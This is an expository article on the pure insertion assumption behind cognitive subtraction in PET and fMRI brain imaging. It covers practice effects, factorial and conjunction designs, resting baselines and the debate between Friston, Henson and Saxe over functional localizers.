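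Pure insertion could still hold if people use the direct route in both tasks and finding a verb happens to lower blood flow near the insula by a fixed amount. PET images alone can't rule this out. But it would mean that people ran the whole process for saying "cake" every time they said "eat", and that the fall in blood flow had nothing to do with that process. If the search for a verb instead suppresses the direct route, pure insertion fails.

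### Fifteen minutes of practice

After people had practiced the verb task with the same list of nouns for less than 15 minutes, the areas that had been most active at first were significantly less active, and activity near the insula had gone up again. Raichle and colleagues could no longer distinguish the pattern from the one for simply repeating words. When they introduced a new list of nouns, the original pattern came back.

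This changes the result of the third subtraction. An experimenter who scanned people on their first attempt would report that finding a verb involves the left frontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the right cerebellum. One who scanned the same people fifteen minutes later, with the same nouns and instructions, would find almost nothing, even though people still look at "cake" and say "eat". The difference between two tasks therefore depends on how people do them, which the names of the tasks don't determine.

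Donders had encountered a milder form of the problem, in which practice only made some responses faster. Here, practice apparently changed how people produced the response. Someone who has answered "eat" to "cake" several times no longer needs to search for a verb and can produce the answer from memory, much as someone reading the word aloud produces "cake".

Practice might have reduced the extra activity simply because people had got used to the words. A new list changes both the words and the answers, so the return of the original pattern doesn't show which of the two matters. *Time Course of Activating Brain Areas in Generating Verbal Associations* (1997) kept the words the same and changed the answers. People saw a word and gave a use for it, and brief practice again reduced the extra activity. When the researchers then asked for a new use for each word on the practised list, the original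 activity reappeared, together with additional activity in the right hemisphere. So familiarity with the words can't be the whole explanation, and having a ready answer seems to matter more.

The same experiment measured when each area became active, which PET can't do because it combines all the activity during a scan into one image. Compared with reading aloud, giving a use first activated frontal areas associated with attention, about 170 milliseconds after the word appeared. A left lateral frontal area followed at 250 milliseconds and Wernicke's area, a region towards the back of the left temporal lobe, at 650. Even if giving a use had added to the processes of reading aloud without changing them, it would have added a sequence of events rather than a single operation.

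### Two circuits

Raichle and colleagues presented their result as a discovery about learning, not as a failure of subtraction. In their view, people have two distinct circuits for choosing what to say, and which one they use depends on how well they have learned the task. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (1998), a later review from the same laboratory, calls this pattern "scaffolding" and "storage". One set of regions supports performance while a task is new. With practice, performance comes to rely on other regions, which may store the learned associations. The review describes a similar shift, in different regions, when people practise tracing a maze, so the effect isn't limited to words.

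## PET experiments that tested the assumption

The single-word studies gave researchers reasons to doubt pure insertion, but they were not designed to test it. A direct test is to add the same operation to two different tasks and see whether brain activity changes by the same amount each time. Three teams published PET experiments of roughly this kind between 1996 and 1999, and all three found that the effects were not additive.

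### Naming objects and colours

Friston and his colleagues illustrated the case for factorial designs with an experiment in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*. People looked at coloured objects or at coloured shapes that didn't depict anything. In some scans they just said "yes" to each picture. In others they named each object, or the colour of each shape, since the shapes had no names. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, report that six people had 12 scans each.

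The two factors are object recognition and phonological retrieval (finding the sound of a word in memory). The design assumes that people recognise an object whenever they see one, even if they only have to say "yes".

The result concerned the left inferotemporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe. Objects raised blood flow there more than shapes did, but only when people had to name what they saw. Finding a name had no effect on the region by itself, since it was no more active when people named the colour of a shape than when they said "yes" to it. These invented numbers follow the same pattern:

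| | Say "yes" | Name it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 50 | 50 |
| Object | 50 | 54 |

The interaction is (54 − 50) − (50 − 50) = 4. An experimenter who had run only two of the four conditions would have seen one of the following differences:

| Subtraction | Difference | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to objects − "yes" to shapes | 0 | The region has no role in recognising objects |
| Name objects − name colours | 4 | The region is for recognising objects |
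| Name colours − "yes" to shapes | 0 | The region has no role in finding names |
| Name objects − "yes" to objects | 4 | The region is for finding names |

All four experiments look reasonable. The top two address the same question but give opposite answers, and so do the bottom two. An experimenter who ran only one of these subtractions would have had no warning that another would contradict it.

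A ladder of tasks, like the one in the word studies, would not have helped. Phillips, in *Experimental Design*, a set of course slides on brain imaging, considers a ladder with three tasks: saying "yes" to shapes, saying "yes" to objects, and naming objects. With the numbers above, the difference between the first two tasks is 0 and the difference between the last two is 4, so the experimenter would conclude that the region is involved in finding names but not in recognising objects. Phillips points out that such a conclusion can be wrong because people may silently name objects while saying "yes", which would add some of the naming activity to the first difference, or because having to name an object may make recognising it more demanding. The fourth condition, naming the colours of shapes, is missing from the ladder, and it at least shows that finding a name is not enough to activate the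 region.

### What the interaction could mean

Friston and his colleagues concluded that finding an object's name changes how inferotemporal cortex responds to the object. A plausible explanation is that people recognise objects more thoroughly when they have to name them. A person can say "yes" to a kettle without recognising it, but has to tell it apart from a teapot to name it. Even then, pure insertion would fail, because adding naming to the task would have changed how recognition ran.

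A bigger problem for the experiment is that the region may help people find the names of objects but not of colours. People choose a colour name such as "red" from a small set, but they have to search thousands of words for an object name such as "kettle". The region would then be active only when people named objects, even if naming did not change recognition at all. In that case, the plain subtraction "name objects − say 'yes' to objects" would have given the right answer about object naming.

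Price, Moore and Humphreys (1996), in *The neural regions sustaining object recognition and naming*, used almost the same four conditions in a PET study. They compared object naming (relative to viewing objects) with colour naming (relative to viewing shapes), which is the same difference of differences, but they interpreted the result in this second way, as areas specific to naming one kind of thing. For objects, these areas were parts of the left temporal lobe, the left anterior insula and the right cerebellum. For colours, they were the left posterior lingual and fusiform gyri, at the back and underside of the brain, and the midline cerebellum.

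The four averages can't distinguish between "naming changes recognition" and "naming an object is a different operation from naming a colour", because the arithmetic is the same for both. A better test would have people name colours in both rows. This would need no new pictures, since the objects were coloured too.

The evidence is also fairly thin. It comes from one region in six people, each of whom had three scans per condition if the researchers divided the scans equally. Friston and Price's 2001 map shows every voxel with p < 0.05, without correcting for the number of voxels. At that threshold, about 500 of 10,000 independent voxels with no real effect would pass by chance. The result is more credible than this suggests, because neighbouring voxels aren't independent and inferotemporal cortex is a plausible place to find an effect of objects.

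Friston and Price add an example from a different experiment, in which people viewed degraded pictures of faces and objects. A region of the right inferotemporal cortex responded more to faces than to objects only when activity in part of the parietal cortex was high. The researchers had varied that activity by showing people the pictures before some of the scans. People viewed pictures throughout this experiment, so the concern about two kinds of naming doesn't apply. But the link between the two regions is a correlation, and seeing a picture beforehand could change activity in both.

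### Clicking, speaking and thinking the answer

Jennings and four colleagues published the second experiment in 1997 as *Cognitive subtractions may not add up*. Jennings, McIntosh and Kapur describe it again and reanalyse the data in *Mapping Neural Interactivity onto Regional Activity* (1998). Twelve people had six scans each. In every scan they saw 48 nouns, each for two seconds, with half a second between nouns. They decided whether each word named something living in three of the scans, and whether it contained the letter "a" in the other three. Only the first decision requires knowing the word's meaning. For each task, people clicked a mouse to answer in one scan, said the answer aloud in another and only thought it in the third.

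If pure insertion holds, the way people answer shouldn't affect the result. They click in both tasks or speak in both tasks, so subtracting the letter task from the meaning task should remove the activity caused by responding and leave the same map each time. Instead, the researchers got three different maps, and the interaction between task and response was statistically significant. The table shows some of the regions with more blood flow in the meaning task.

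| Region | Mouse click | Spoken | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal | Yes (largest) | Yes | Yes (very small) |
| Left superior temporal | Yes | No | No |
| Right middle frontal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anterior cingulate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right cerebellum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left fusiform | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right inferior parietal | No | No | Yes |

Some of these differences could be artifacts of the threshold. A region that barely passes it with one response and barely fails with another is marked "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, even though its activity hardly changed. The significant interaction came from a test of the whole pattern, so it is good evidence that the maps differed somewhere, but not that every row of the table shows a real difference.

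Subtraction did correctly identify the left inferior frontal cortex, which appears in all three columns and in many other studies of word meaning. But the size of the increase depended on the response, and someone running a smaller study with silent answers might have missed it.

The right frontal result is more worrying for the rest of the literature. Most studies of word meaning have people respond by speaking, and speaking was the only response that produced no significant increase in the right middle frontal cortex. Jennings and colleagues suggest that researchers may therefore have overlooked the region's role. If so, the choice of response, which most experimenters would consider a detail, had influenced which brain regions were thought to process word meaning.

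To check whether people had tried less hard in some conditions, the researchers tested their memory for the words afterwards. People remember words better after thinking about their meaning than after checking their letters. This advantage appeared for all three types of response, and memory levels were similar. The test was especially useful for silent answers, which nobody could mark. Accuracy in the meaning and letter tasks was 98% and 99% when people spoke, and 94% and 99% when they clicked a mouse. The interaction between task and response type in accuracy was not significant. Still, the meaning task was hardest relative to the letter task with the mouse, which also gave the largest frontal increase, so difficulty could have made a small contribution.

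The word studies had left open whether the anterior cingulate responded to meaning or to attention. In this experiment, its activity did not increase significantly when people answered silently, though they presumably still considered the meaning. Jennings and colleagues suspect that the region helps to organise a response once the decision is made. But people made the same kinds of response in the letter task, so if the region did only this, and did it equally in both tasks, its activity would have cancelled out in the subtraction. Its activity must therefore have depended on the combination of task and response type.

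### Why the effects might not add

Additivity fails when activity in one region changes how strongly another region responds to its inputs. Jennings and colleagues cite an argument by the neuropsychologist Justine Sergent that additivity requires information to pass through the brain in one direction, without feedback. This is slightly too strong, because a system with feedback can still be additive if each region's activity is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs.

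Friston and Price believe that this is common in the brain. On their account, connections that carry information forward from the senses mostly drive activity in the regions they reach, while backward connections mostly adjust how the regions they reach respond. They give an example from an fMRI experiment in which people watched identical moving dots and either looked for changes in speed or didn't. In their model of the data, a given input from an earlier visual area produced a larger response in V5, an area specialised for motion, when the posterior parietal cortex was active. If naming affects inferotemporal cortex in a similar way, an experimenter should expect an interaction. They acknowledge that the naming experiment provides no evidence about where such an influence comes from.

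Jennings and colleagues looked for a comparable mechanism in their own data. They estimated how strongly eight regions influenced one another, using correlations across people and the known anatomical connections in monkeys. The influences as a whole differed between the three responses (p < 0.001). A smaller set, including those between the left inferior frontal and left superior temporal cortex, did not differ significantly, and the researchers propose that this set forms a common network for processing meaning. The idea is reasonable, but the test is weak, because they chose these connections for looking similar in all three conditions and had only 12 people.

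### A speech task and its parts

In neither experiment could the researchers measure the added operation by itself. Nobody can decide whether a horse is alive without first reading or hearing the word. Sidtis, Strother and colleagues (1999), in *Are brain functions really additive?*, chose a task whose supposed parts people can perform separately. The task was repeating a syllable, and the parts were phonation (producing sound with the voice) and repeatedly closing the lips. If R is the baseline, v is phonation and l is closing the lips, the theory says:

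phonation task = R + v

lip task = R + l

syllable task = R + v + l

It follows that

syllable task − phonation task = l = lip task − R.

The left side is an ordinary cognitive subtraction, and the right side comes from having people close their lips and do nothing else. If the parts add, the two sides should match. This is like checking the two-minute estimate for posting a letter by timing someone who posts letters without walking anywhere.

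Thirteen right-handed people did one task per scanning session, repeating it four times. Comparing sessions risks confusing differences between tasks with differences between days, so six of them later did all three tasks in one session. In both arrangements, subtraction gave significantly different results from comparing the individual tasks with a simple baseline.

This is discouraging, because repeating a syllable ought to be an easy case. The weak point is the claim that the task consists only of closing the lips and using the voice. Saying "pa" over and over also requires timing the two together. Pure insertion fails whether combining them adds a new process or changes an existing one, since its definition rules out both. If coordination is a separate operation, adding it to the list of operations might make the subtraction valid, but a longer list won't help if people close their lips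 differently when they are also using their voices.

The mismatch could also come from measuring blood flow instead of neural activity. If both parts of the task use the same patch of motor cortex, and blood flow there levels off at high activity, the increases for the two parts would add up to more than the increase for the whole task. This would happen even if the underlying neural activity added perfectly.

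### What a factorial design costs

A factorial design measures interactions only between the factors in the experiment, and the number of conditions grows quickly with each added factor. A task with five operations has ten pairs that might interact. Testing all the combinations would take 2⁵ = 32 conditions, some of which people might not be able to perform. Each participant in the naming experiment had only 12 scans.

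Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences. Suppose an experimenter has N scans, each with independent noise of variance σ². The difference between two conditions has variance 4σ²/N if the scans are divided equally between them, whereas an interaction has variance 16σ²/N because the same scans must be divided among four conditions. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely as the simple difference takes four times as many scans.

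In their 2011 review, Friston and Price write that researchers must exclude interactions between the old and new parts of a task before crediting activation to the new part. This requirement makes it hard to justify a subtraction with a small factorial study, because a non-significant interaction may be compatible both with no interaction and with one as large as the effect itself.

Henson argues in *A comment on Sternberg (2011)* that if measurement and processing can both be nonlinear, even a crossover interaction can't show whether a task involves more than one module. Such an interaction survives any rescaling that preserves order, but a single nonlinear module could have produced it. The PET experiments can therefore provide evidence against additivity without showing how many separate operations there are.

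### Looking for what several subtractions share

Price and Friston (1997) proposed another remedy in *Cognitive Conjunction*. A conjunction uses two or more pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ by the same operation. The experimenter subtracts within each pair and keeps only the regions that are active in every subtraction.

They tried this on naming. Four regions were active whether people named words, objects, letters or colours: the midline cerebellum, the left thalamus, the left frontal operculum and the left posterior basal temporal lobe. Price, Moore and Humphreys had also associated the last of these with naming both objects and colours.

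One advantage of a conjunction is that the baselines can be less carefully matched. Phillips uses the example of recognising a famous face to show why matching is usually difficult. If the baseline is an unfamiliar face, people may try to recognise that too, and the subtraction will remove some of the operation of interest, but if the baseline is very different, several operations will change at once. In a conjunction, each pair of task and baseline can contain unwanted differences, provided that the pairs don't share them.

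Price and Friston also claim that conjunction does not depend on pure insertion. To see how far this is true, write the difference in each pair as

D₁ = p + i₁ + u₁

D₂ = p + i₂ + u₂

where p is the shared operation, i is its interaction with the rest of that pair's task and u is any other difference between the conditions. If i₁ and i₂ affect different regions, and so do u₁ and u₂, only p will appear in both maps. The interactions can then be large without doing any harm, which is a real improvement on a single subtraction.

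But every pair may share the same interaction. Suppose that people look more closely at anything they have to name, whether a word, an object or a patch of colour. Visual areas will then be more active during naming in every pair, and the conjunction will include them as regions for naming. A shared confound can have the same result. If people say a different word each time in all the naming tasks but repeat one word in all the baselines, the effects of varied speech will also survive the conjunction.

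In 2011, Friston and Price described a stricter version that looks for shared activation without an interaction between the factors. This doesn't solve the problem, because an interaction that is equally large in both pairs cancels out in D₁ − D₂. An example is the walker who always hurries after posting a letter, with or without a suitcase.

Conjunction therefore relaxes the pure insertion assumption without removing it. The experimenter no longer has to assume that adding p changes nothing else, only that it doesn't change the same other thing in every pair. This is more plausible when the pairs differ greatly. However, the method misses anything specific to one pair. In the 1996 experiment, for example, a conjunction of object naming and colour naming would have excluded the inferotemporal region, because it was active for only one of them.

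Many researchers also used a statistical test that could not support their conclusion. *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) examined the standard conjunction test, which Friston and others had introduced in 1999. The test takes the smallest test statistic at each voxel and calculates how often it would be that high if none of the effects existed. A significant result therefore means that at least one effect is real, but Nichols and colleagues found that researchers very often took it to mean that all of them were.

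If no effect exists, the chance that four independent comparisons all pass a threshold of p < α is α⁴. Setting α⁴ = 0.05 gives α = 0.47, so a voxel counts as significant if every comparison reaches p < 0.47. If three effects are very strong and the fourth doesn't exist, the voxel will still pass 47% of the time.

Nichols and colleagues recommend requiring each comparison to be significant individually. In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) responded by redefining a conjunction as the presence of k or more effects, and they agree that the usual test can show only that at least one effect is present. The naming study came two years before the disputed test, so the criticism applies to later work.

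### Changing the task or changing a factor

Sternberg places Donders's subtraction under "task comparison" and contrasts it with process decomposition. As Friston and Price explain in their 2011 review, an experimenter using cognitive subtraction changes the task qualitatively to add a new operation. In process decomposition, the task stays the same and the experimenter varies the stimuli or the context along two or more factors. The additive-factors method for reaction times works this way and doesn't need pure insertion.

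A four-cell design does not by itself meet this standard. The 1996 experiment changed the stimulus between rows, but it changed the task between columns, from saying "yes" to naming. Jennings and colleagues varied the decision and the form of the answer, both of which changed what people had to do. Sidtis and colleagues compared three different tasks. All three experiments could test for additivity, but they still compared tasks.

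Friston and Price give an example closer to Sternberg's recommendation. People say a name in every condition, while the experimenter varies how common the name is and whether people see a picture or the written name. The experimenter then checks whether the effect of a rare name is larger for pictures than for written names.

This design can't do everything that subtraction was meant to do. Phillips notes that when researchers vary a quantity in steps, they need a baseline to detect activity that stays the same at every step. Without one, they will miss a region that is equally active for common and rare names. The line between a task and a factor is also not always clear. Replacing a picture with a written word doesn't change the instruction to say the name, but a practised reader can go almost directly from print to speech, which isn't possible with a picture.

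### The view from 2011, and what researchers still do

Friston and Price's 2011 review describes how early brain-mapping researchers added a process to a task, subtracted the original task's activation, and credited the remaining activation to the added process. They call this "our first misconception". They say that factorial designs have since become the mainstay of brain imaging, and that their own unit had not used a design with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade.

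They support the wider claim with a search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Among papers that mentioned the brain and either fMRI or PET, 1,854 included the word "interaction" and 1,615 included "subtraction". A separate search for cognitive conjunctions found 195. These counts are weak evidence of what researchers were doing, because "interaction" also appears in papers about conversations and drugs, and people who subtract one condition from another often call it a contrast without using the word "subtraction".

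Later descriptions of the field suggest that plain subtraction remained common. According to *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* (2018), most experimental designs in neuroscience compare a task with a resting state, which is about the least controlled subtraction available. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) advises researchers separating two kinds of memory with fMRI to use conditions that differ only in the target process, and calls this pure insertion. A 2025 primer by Jones and colleagues presents cognitive subtraction as the classic design and a "useful starting point", and interaction designs as one way to go further. None of these works counts how many studies use each design, so they are better evidence of what researchers consider normal than of exact proportions.

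Most imaging studies of creativity subtracted a non-creative condition from a creative one, according to *Mind the gap*, a 2014 review. Some compared problems that people solved by sudden insight with problems they solved by analysis, sorting them by whether people reported an "Aha!" feeling. But the review points out that people who solve a problem by insight may first get stuck and then have to see the problem in a new way. The difference between the two conditions includes all of these steps. The experimenters hadn't inserted any of them, because they assigned problems to conditions only after people had solved them.

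## The dispute over functional localizers in fMRI

fMRI needs no radioactive tracer, so a session can yield hundreds of images of each person, compared with about a dozen in a PET experiment. Jones and colleagues describe a typical whole-brain scan as one image every two or three seconds, with a resolution of about 3 millimetres.

The faster scans let researchers mix trial types in an unpredictable order. Blood flow responds slowly, so the response to one picture overlaps with the response to the next. To separate them, researchers predict the signals that faces alone and houses alone would produce, then find the combination that best fits the data. This method requires irregular timing. If a house followed every face after two seconds, the two predicted signals would rise and fall almost together, and researchers couldn't tell which pictures had caused the rise. The method also requires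 that overlapping responses add together.

As in reaction-time experiments, mixing the trials stops people from preparing differently for each kind. Researchers can also look for the preparation by varying the gaps between trials and measuring activity that persists through them. They can also sort trials afterwards by what the person did, for example by scanning people as they learn words and comparing activity for the words they later remember with activity for the words they forget. As in the "Aha!" studies, this contrast isn't an insertion, and people may just have been more alert when they saw the words they remembered.

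Most fMRI maps are still contrasts. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives an example from research on recollection, which is vivid memory rather than a mere feeling of familiarity. People study pairs of words and then see some of the pairs intact and others recombined. Recognising an intact pair is supposed to involve both recollection and familiarity, and recognising a recombined pair only familiarity, so subtracting the activity for recombined pairs from the activity for intact pairs should isolate recollection. But a person who sees "cake" with the wrong partner may well recollect the right one, and the subtraction would then remove some of the activity due to recollection too.

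### Rest is not zero

The evidence is against treating rest as a "passive null condition" (*Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?*), as experimenters do when they subtract it. The midline areas that Raichle found less active during tasks belong to a larger set, which also includes parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. Some researchers concluded that the brain has an organised "default mode" of activity, which tasks interrupt.

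In 2001, Craig Stark and Larry Squire tested how much this matters for memory research in *When zero is not zero*. They compared rest with several other baselines, such as deciding whether digits were odd or even. The medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories, was substantially more active during rest than during the alternatives. Using rest as the baseline could shrink the apparent effect of a memory task, remove it or reverse its sign. These invented numbers show all three, with activity of 104 at rest and 100 during the digit task:

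| Task | Activity | Minus rest | Minus digit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at new pictures | 107 | 3 | 7 |
| Looking at familiar pictures | 104 | 0 | 4 |
| Looking at very familiar pictures | 102 | −2 | 2 |

An experimenter who used rest as the baseline would conclude that the region responds to new pictures, does not respond to familiar ones and is deactivated by very familiar ones. With the digit task as the baseline, the same experimenter would conclude that it responds to all three. As with saying nouns and verbs, the picture task may not include everything that happens during rest, because people may reminisce and plan while resting and stop when the task begins.

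The digit task isn't a true zero either, since it may engage or suppress the medial temporal lobe. But the difference between new and familiar pictures is 3 with either baseline, because the baseline cancels out. Experimenters can therefore compare two conditions of interest without a true zero, but whether a region counts as "active" during one of them depends on the baseline they subtract.

This matters when doctors use fMRI to map a patient's language areas before brain surgery. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* reports that rest is still a common baseline in clinical scans and in many commercial protocols. People talk to themselves at rest, so subtracting it can hide some of the language areas. The paper's maps from a word-meaning task change when a tone task replaces rest as the baseline. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer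 for Preoperative Language Mapping* (2022) describes the opposite problem, that subtracting rest fails to remove activity the language task shares with other tasks, such as activity from seeing the words and staying alert.

### Finding the face area in each person

A functional localizer is a contrast that researchers use to pick out, in each person's brain, the voxels that they will study further. The best-known one finds the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more to faces than to objects. The method works like this:

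1. Scan a person for a few minutes while they look at faces and at objects.
2. At each voxel, subtract the response to objects from the response to faces.
3. In the fusiform gyrus, select the connected voxels where the difference passes a threshold.
4. Scan the same person in a separate experiment, for instance with upright and upside-down faces.
5. Average the response across the selected voxels in each new condition, and compare the conditions.

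Researchers repeat this with each person and then combine the results from step 5. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defend the method mainly by arguing that brains differ. Even after software stretches everyone's brain to fit a standard template, the same functional region lands in different places. If a region is 10 millimetres across and lies 10 millimetres further forward in one person than in another, the two don't overlap at all. Saxe and colleagues show that the face area responded less to faces and more to other things when researchers defined it from the group's combined data than when they defined it in each person separately.

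Step 2 is an ordinary cognitive subtraction, so it can have the usual confounds. For example, people may pay more attention to faces than to bottles. But the localizer only has to find a region to measure, and later experiments can test what that region does.

One example is Epstein and Kanwisher's work on the "parahippocampal place area", which Saxe and colleagues describe. This area responded much more strongly to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. Furnished rooms have both many objects and a spatial layout, so the contrast couldn't show which mattered. Epstein and Kanwisher used this contrast to select the voxels, then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture rearranged at random without the room. The empty rooms produced a very strong response, with no detectable difference from the response to furnished ones. This suggests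 that the layout matters rather than the objects, though an imprecise experiment could miss a real difference.

A localizer can also reveal effects that are too small for a whole-brain search to find. Saxe and colleagues describe three neighbouring regions that all respond to photographs of bodies. Only one, the right extrastriate body area, responded more to body parts seen from someone else's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people did not detect this difference. Laboratories in Wales and the United States both found it, using different pictures and scanners. They could tell that they were studying the same region because they had each identified it with a localizer.

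### A missing cell

Friston, Henson and three colleagues criticised the method in *A critique of functional localizers*, which *NeuroImage* published in 2006 together with Saxe and colleagues' defence. They argued that "people who like localizers should like factorial designs even more". Friston had made the case for factorial designs ten years earlier, using the naming experiment. Friston and Henson (2006) then answered the defence in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

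Their main objection is that a separate localizer assumes that a region's preference doesn't depend on context. They use the example of a face localizer in which people do an N-back task, comparing each picture with the one they saw N pictures earlier. The main experiment then uses a different task. Suppose that in the main experiment people judge how old each face looks, and that the face area responds as follows (invented numbers):

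| | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| N-back task (localizer) | 10 | 14 |
| Judging age (main experiment) | not measured | 20 |

The response to faces is 6 higher in the main experiment, but the experimenter can't tell why without also measuring the response when people judge the age of kettles. If that response would have been 16, then judging age adds 6 for both faces and kettles, and the region responds more strongly to faces by 4 in both tasks. If it would have been 10, the difference between faces and kettles has grown from 4 to 10, an interaction of 6.

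This objection is about pure insertion. An experimenter who uses the preference measured in the N-back task to interpret the other task assumes that the preference doesn't change with the task. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that localized regions have a strikingly consistent position and selectivity across scanning sessions. This eases the worry about noise, but repeating the same localizer doesn't show whether the preference would hold in a different task.

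The harm the assumption does depends on what researchers conclude. They need to assume that the preference is constant if they call the selected voxels "the face area" and treat any activity there as a sign that people are processing faces, but not if they report only that those voxels responded more to upright faces than to upside-down ones. Voxel selection can also suffer, because a localizer that uses the N-back task will miss any voxels that prefer faces only when people judge age.

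Friston and Henson propose showing faces and objects in both tasks, within one experiment, and using the overall difference between faces and objects to decide where to look for the other effects. This fills the missing cell, but researchers can also fill it by adding objects to the main experiment and keeping a separate localizer.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Saxe and colleagues' strongest argument for separate data is statistical. They criticise what they call "voxel-sniffing", in which researchers predict that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, search the area for the voxel that shows this most clearly, and then present that voxel's response as evidence. Suppose 1,000 independent voxels have no real effect and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest will show a difference of about 3.2 on average. If the researchers measure the same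 voxel in new data, the expected difference is zero.

Saxe and colleagues say that a factorial design has this problem if researchers use one of its main effects to find the region and then measure the same effect there. Friston and Henson call this "a remarkable statement", because nobody should use an effect to constrain the search for that same effect. They propose that researchers select voxels by the difference in response to faces and objects, then test the effect of the task or the interaction. These are orthogonal to the first effect, meaning that noise that exaggerates the first effect does not tend to exaggerate them.

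The arithmetic supports them. The face effect adds the two face cells and subtracts the two object cells. The task effect adds the two age cells and subtracts the two N-back cells. If the noise in each cell is independent and has variance σ², the covariance of the two effects is the sum over the four cells of the products of their signs:

(+1)(+1)σ² + (+1)(−1)σ² + (−1)(+1)σ² + (−1)(−1)σ² = 0.

This depends on the cells being equally noisy. If the cell for judging the age of faces has half as many trials as the others, its average has twice the variance, and the total is 2σ² − σ² − σ² + σ² = σ². Voxels selected for a large face effect will then tend to show an exaggerated task effect too. Friston and Henson's proposal is therefore sound for a balanced design but not for every design.

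Saxe and colleagues are right that some questions require an unbiased estimate of the localizing effect. In the place-area study, for example, the researchers needed to compare responses to furnished and empty rooms. If they had selected voxels that responded strongly to furnished rooms and used the same data for the comparison, noise would have inflated the response to furnished rooms and made empty rooms look less effective than they were. Friston and Henson reply that replicating the localizing effect with a separate scan has no advantage, because one test on all the data is more efficient than splitting the data in half. That efficiency helps to detect an effect but doesn't correct an exaggerated estimate of its size.

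The two sides also disagree about statistical power. Saxe and colleagues claim that localizers give a "massive increase" in power because researchers test a few regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels. With 30,000 voxels, the simplest correction for multiple tests requires p < 0.0000017 at a voxel, while a single region needs only p < 0.05. Friston and Henson call the claim "nonsense" because anyone can restrict a voxel-by-voxel analysis to the same region and apply the milder correction. They are right that the gain comes from searching a smaller volume, which a localizer is only one way to choose. Saxe and colleagues have better evidence from what researchers did in practice. Of 1,705 papers in one database that gave a p-value for a brain location, 49% gave only uncorrected p-values.

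Saxe and colleagues add that a factorial design can waste scanning time on conditions of no interest. With 120 trials, a comparison between two conditions has a standard error of 0.18σ if each gets 60 trials, but 0.26σ if two more conditions reduce that to 30. Friston and Henson reply that the extra data improve the estimate of the noise. This is true, but the benefit is usually much smaller than the loss of precision from having fewer trials per condition. A separate localizer also takes up scanning time.

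### What an average can hide

Friston and Henson also object to averaging across the selected voxels. They say this gives an unbiased estimate only if all the voxels respond alike. If half the voxels rise by 2 and half fall by 2, the average change is zero. They prefer to use the localizer to limit the search and then report where within the region each effect occurs.

Saxe and colleagues agree that a region may contain finer structure and treat this as a question for experiments. They cite a study by Spiridon and Kanwisher in which the pattern of activity across voxels in the face area distinguished faces from other things but not, for instance, bottles from shoes. This supports their view that the region is specialised for faces, though each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

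Using a localizer to examine only one region also can't show that an effect is specific to that region. Saxe and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring several regions or analysing the whole brain as well. Friston and Henson think the second suggestion undermines the case for localizers, because a whole-brain analysis already includes every region that a localizer could select.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that functional regions vary in position and that researchers can analyse each person separately. Friston and Henson say the dispute was never about this. Neither side thinks the localizer has to run in a separate session, and neither defends testing an effect with the same data used to select the voxels. Saxe and colleagues call factorial designs the best way to test how several factors affect a region, and recommend combining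 them with an independent localizer. This combination could address both the missing cell and the biased selection, but it would require more scanning.

Friston and Henson also complained that reviewers were demanding localizers from researchers who had no interest in the regions being localized. They reported that a journal had rejected one of Friston's papers after a reviewer asked for the approach "now standard in the field". They also thought that the name "fusiform face area" had led people to overlook other regions that respond to faces, in the occipital and superior temporal cortex. Saxe and colleagues thought such names were worth that risk because they let researchers say exactly which region a result concerns.

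Friston and Henson suspected that localizers would disappear as scans became more detailed. Sixteen years later, researchers were still developing new ones for surgical patients, and others have since applied the method to language models.

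## Whether subtraction assumes what it sets out to show

Both sides in the localizer dispute took it for granted that comparing two tasks can reveal something about how the mind works. Nine years earlier, the psychologists Van Orden and Paap (1997), in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, had denied this. They accused researchers who subtract PET images of circular reasoning, and their argument goes roughly like this:

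1. To choose two tasks that differ in one mental component, a researcher needs a correct theory of the components in both tasks.
2. To credit the difference between the images to that component, the researcher needs the components to be separate modules that pass information forward without feedback.
3. Before the experiment, the researcher knows neither that the theory is correct nor that the mind has such modules.
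4. So the images can't reveal the mind's components.

Van Orden and Paap also think it unlikely that such a theory or such modules exist, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody knows yet. Researchers who don't know can still draw a conditional conclusion, such as "if this task analysis is right, this region finds verbs", and test the analysis later, but the conclusion is useless if the analysis is wrong.

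A commentary on the website of the radio station WVAS (2012) applies the argument to judging whether two words rhyme. A researcher might scan people while they make this judgement and again while they only listen, then attribute the difference to judging. But people hear a sound more easily when they expect it, so someone listening for a rhyme may also hear the words differently. A region that is more active during the rhyming task might be comparing the two sounds or helping people listen more closely. Both theories predict the same image, so a researcher who labels the region "rhyme judgement" is taking that label from a theory rather than from the image.

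### Roskies's reply

The philosopher Adina Roskies answered in *Saving Subtraction* (2010). She rejects the claims that subtractive imaging is fundamentally flawed, that it is unfalsifiable and that it can't tell us anything about the mind. She accepts that some of the criticisms are justified and that they bring out real difficulties in studying the mind's physical basis. She also lists three assumptions that she thinks imaging does need, which van Rooij and Holden, two defenders of Van Orden's position, quote in *Are Cognitive Functions Localizable?* (2013), an exchange of letters:

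- "brain instantiates mind"
- "different localized regions of tissue have different and stable functionalities"
- "blood flow is a guide to neural activity"

The list does not include a correct theory of the task or an absence of feedback. If Roskies is right, researchers can start with an imperfect task analysis and still learn something.

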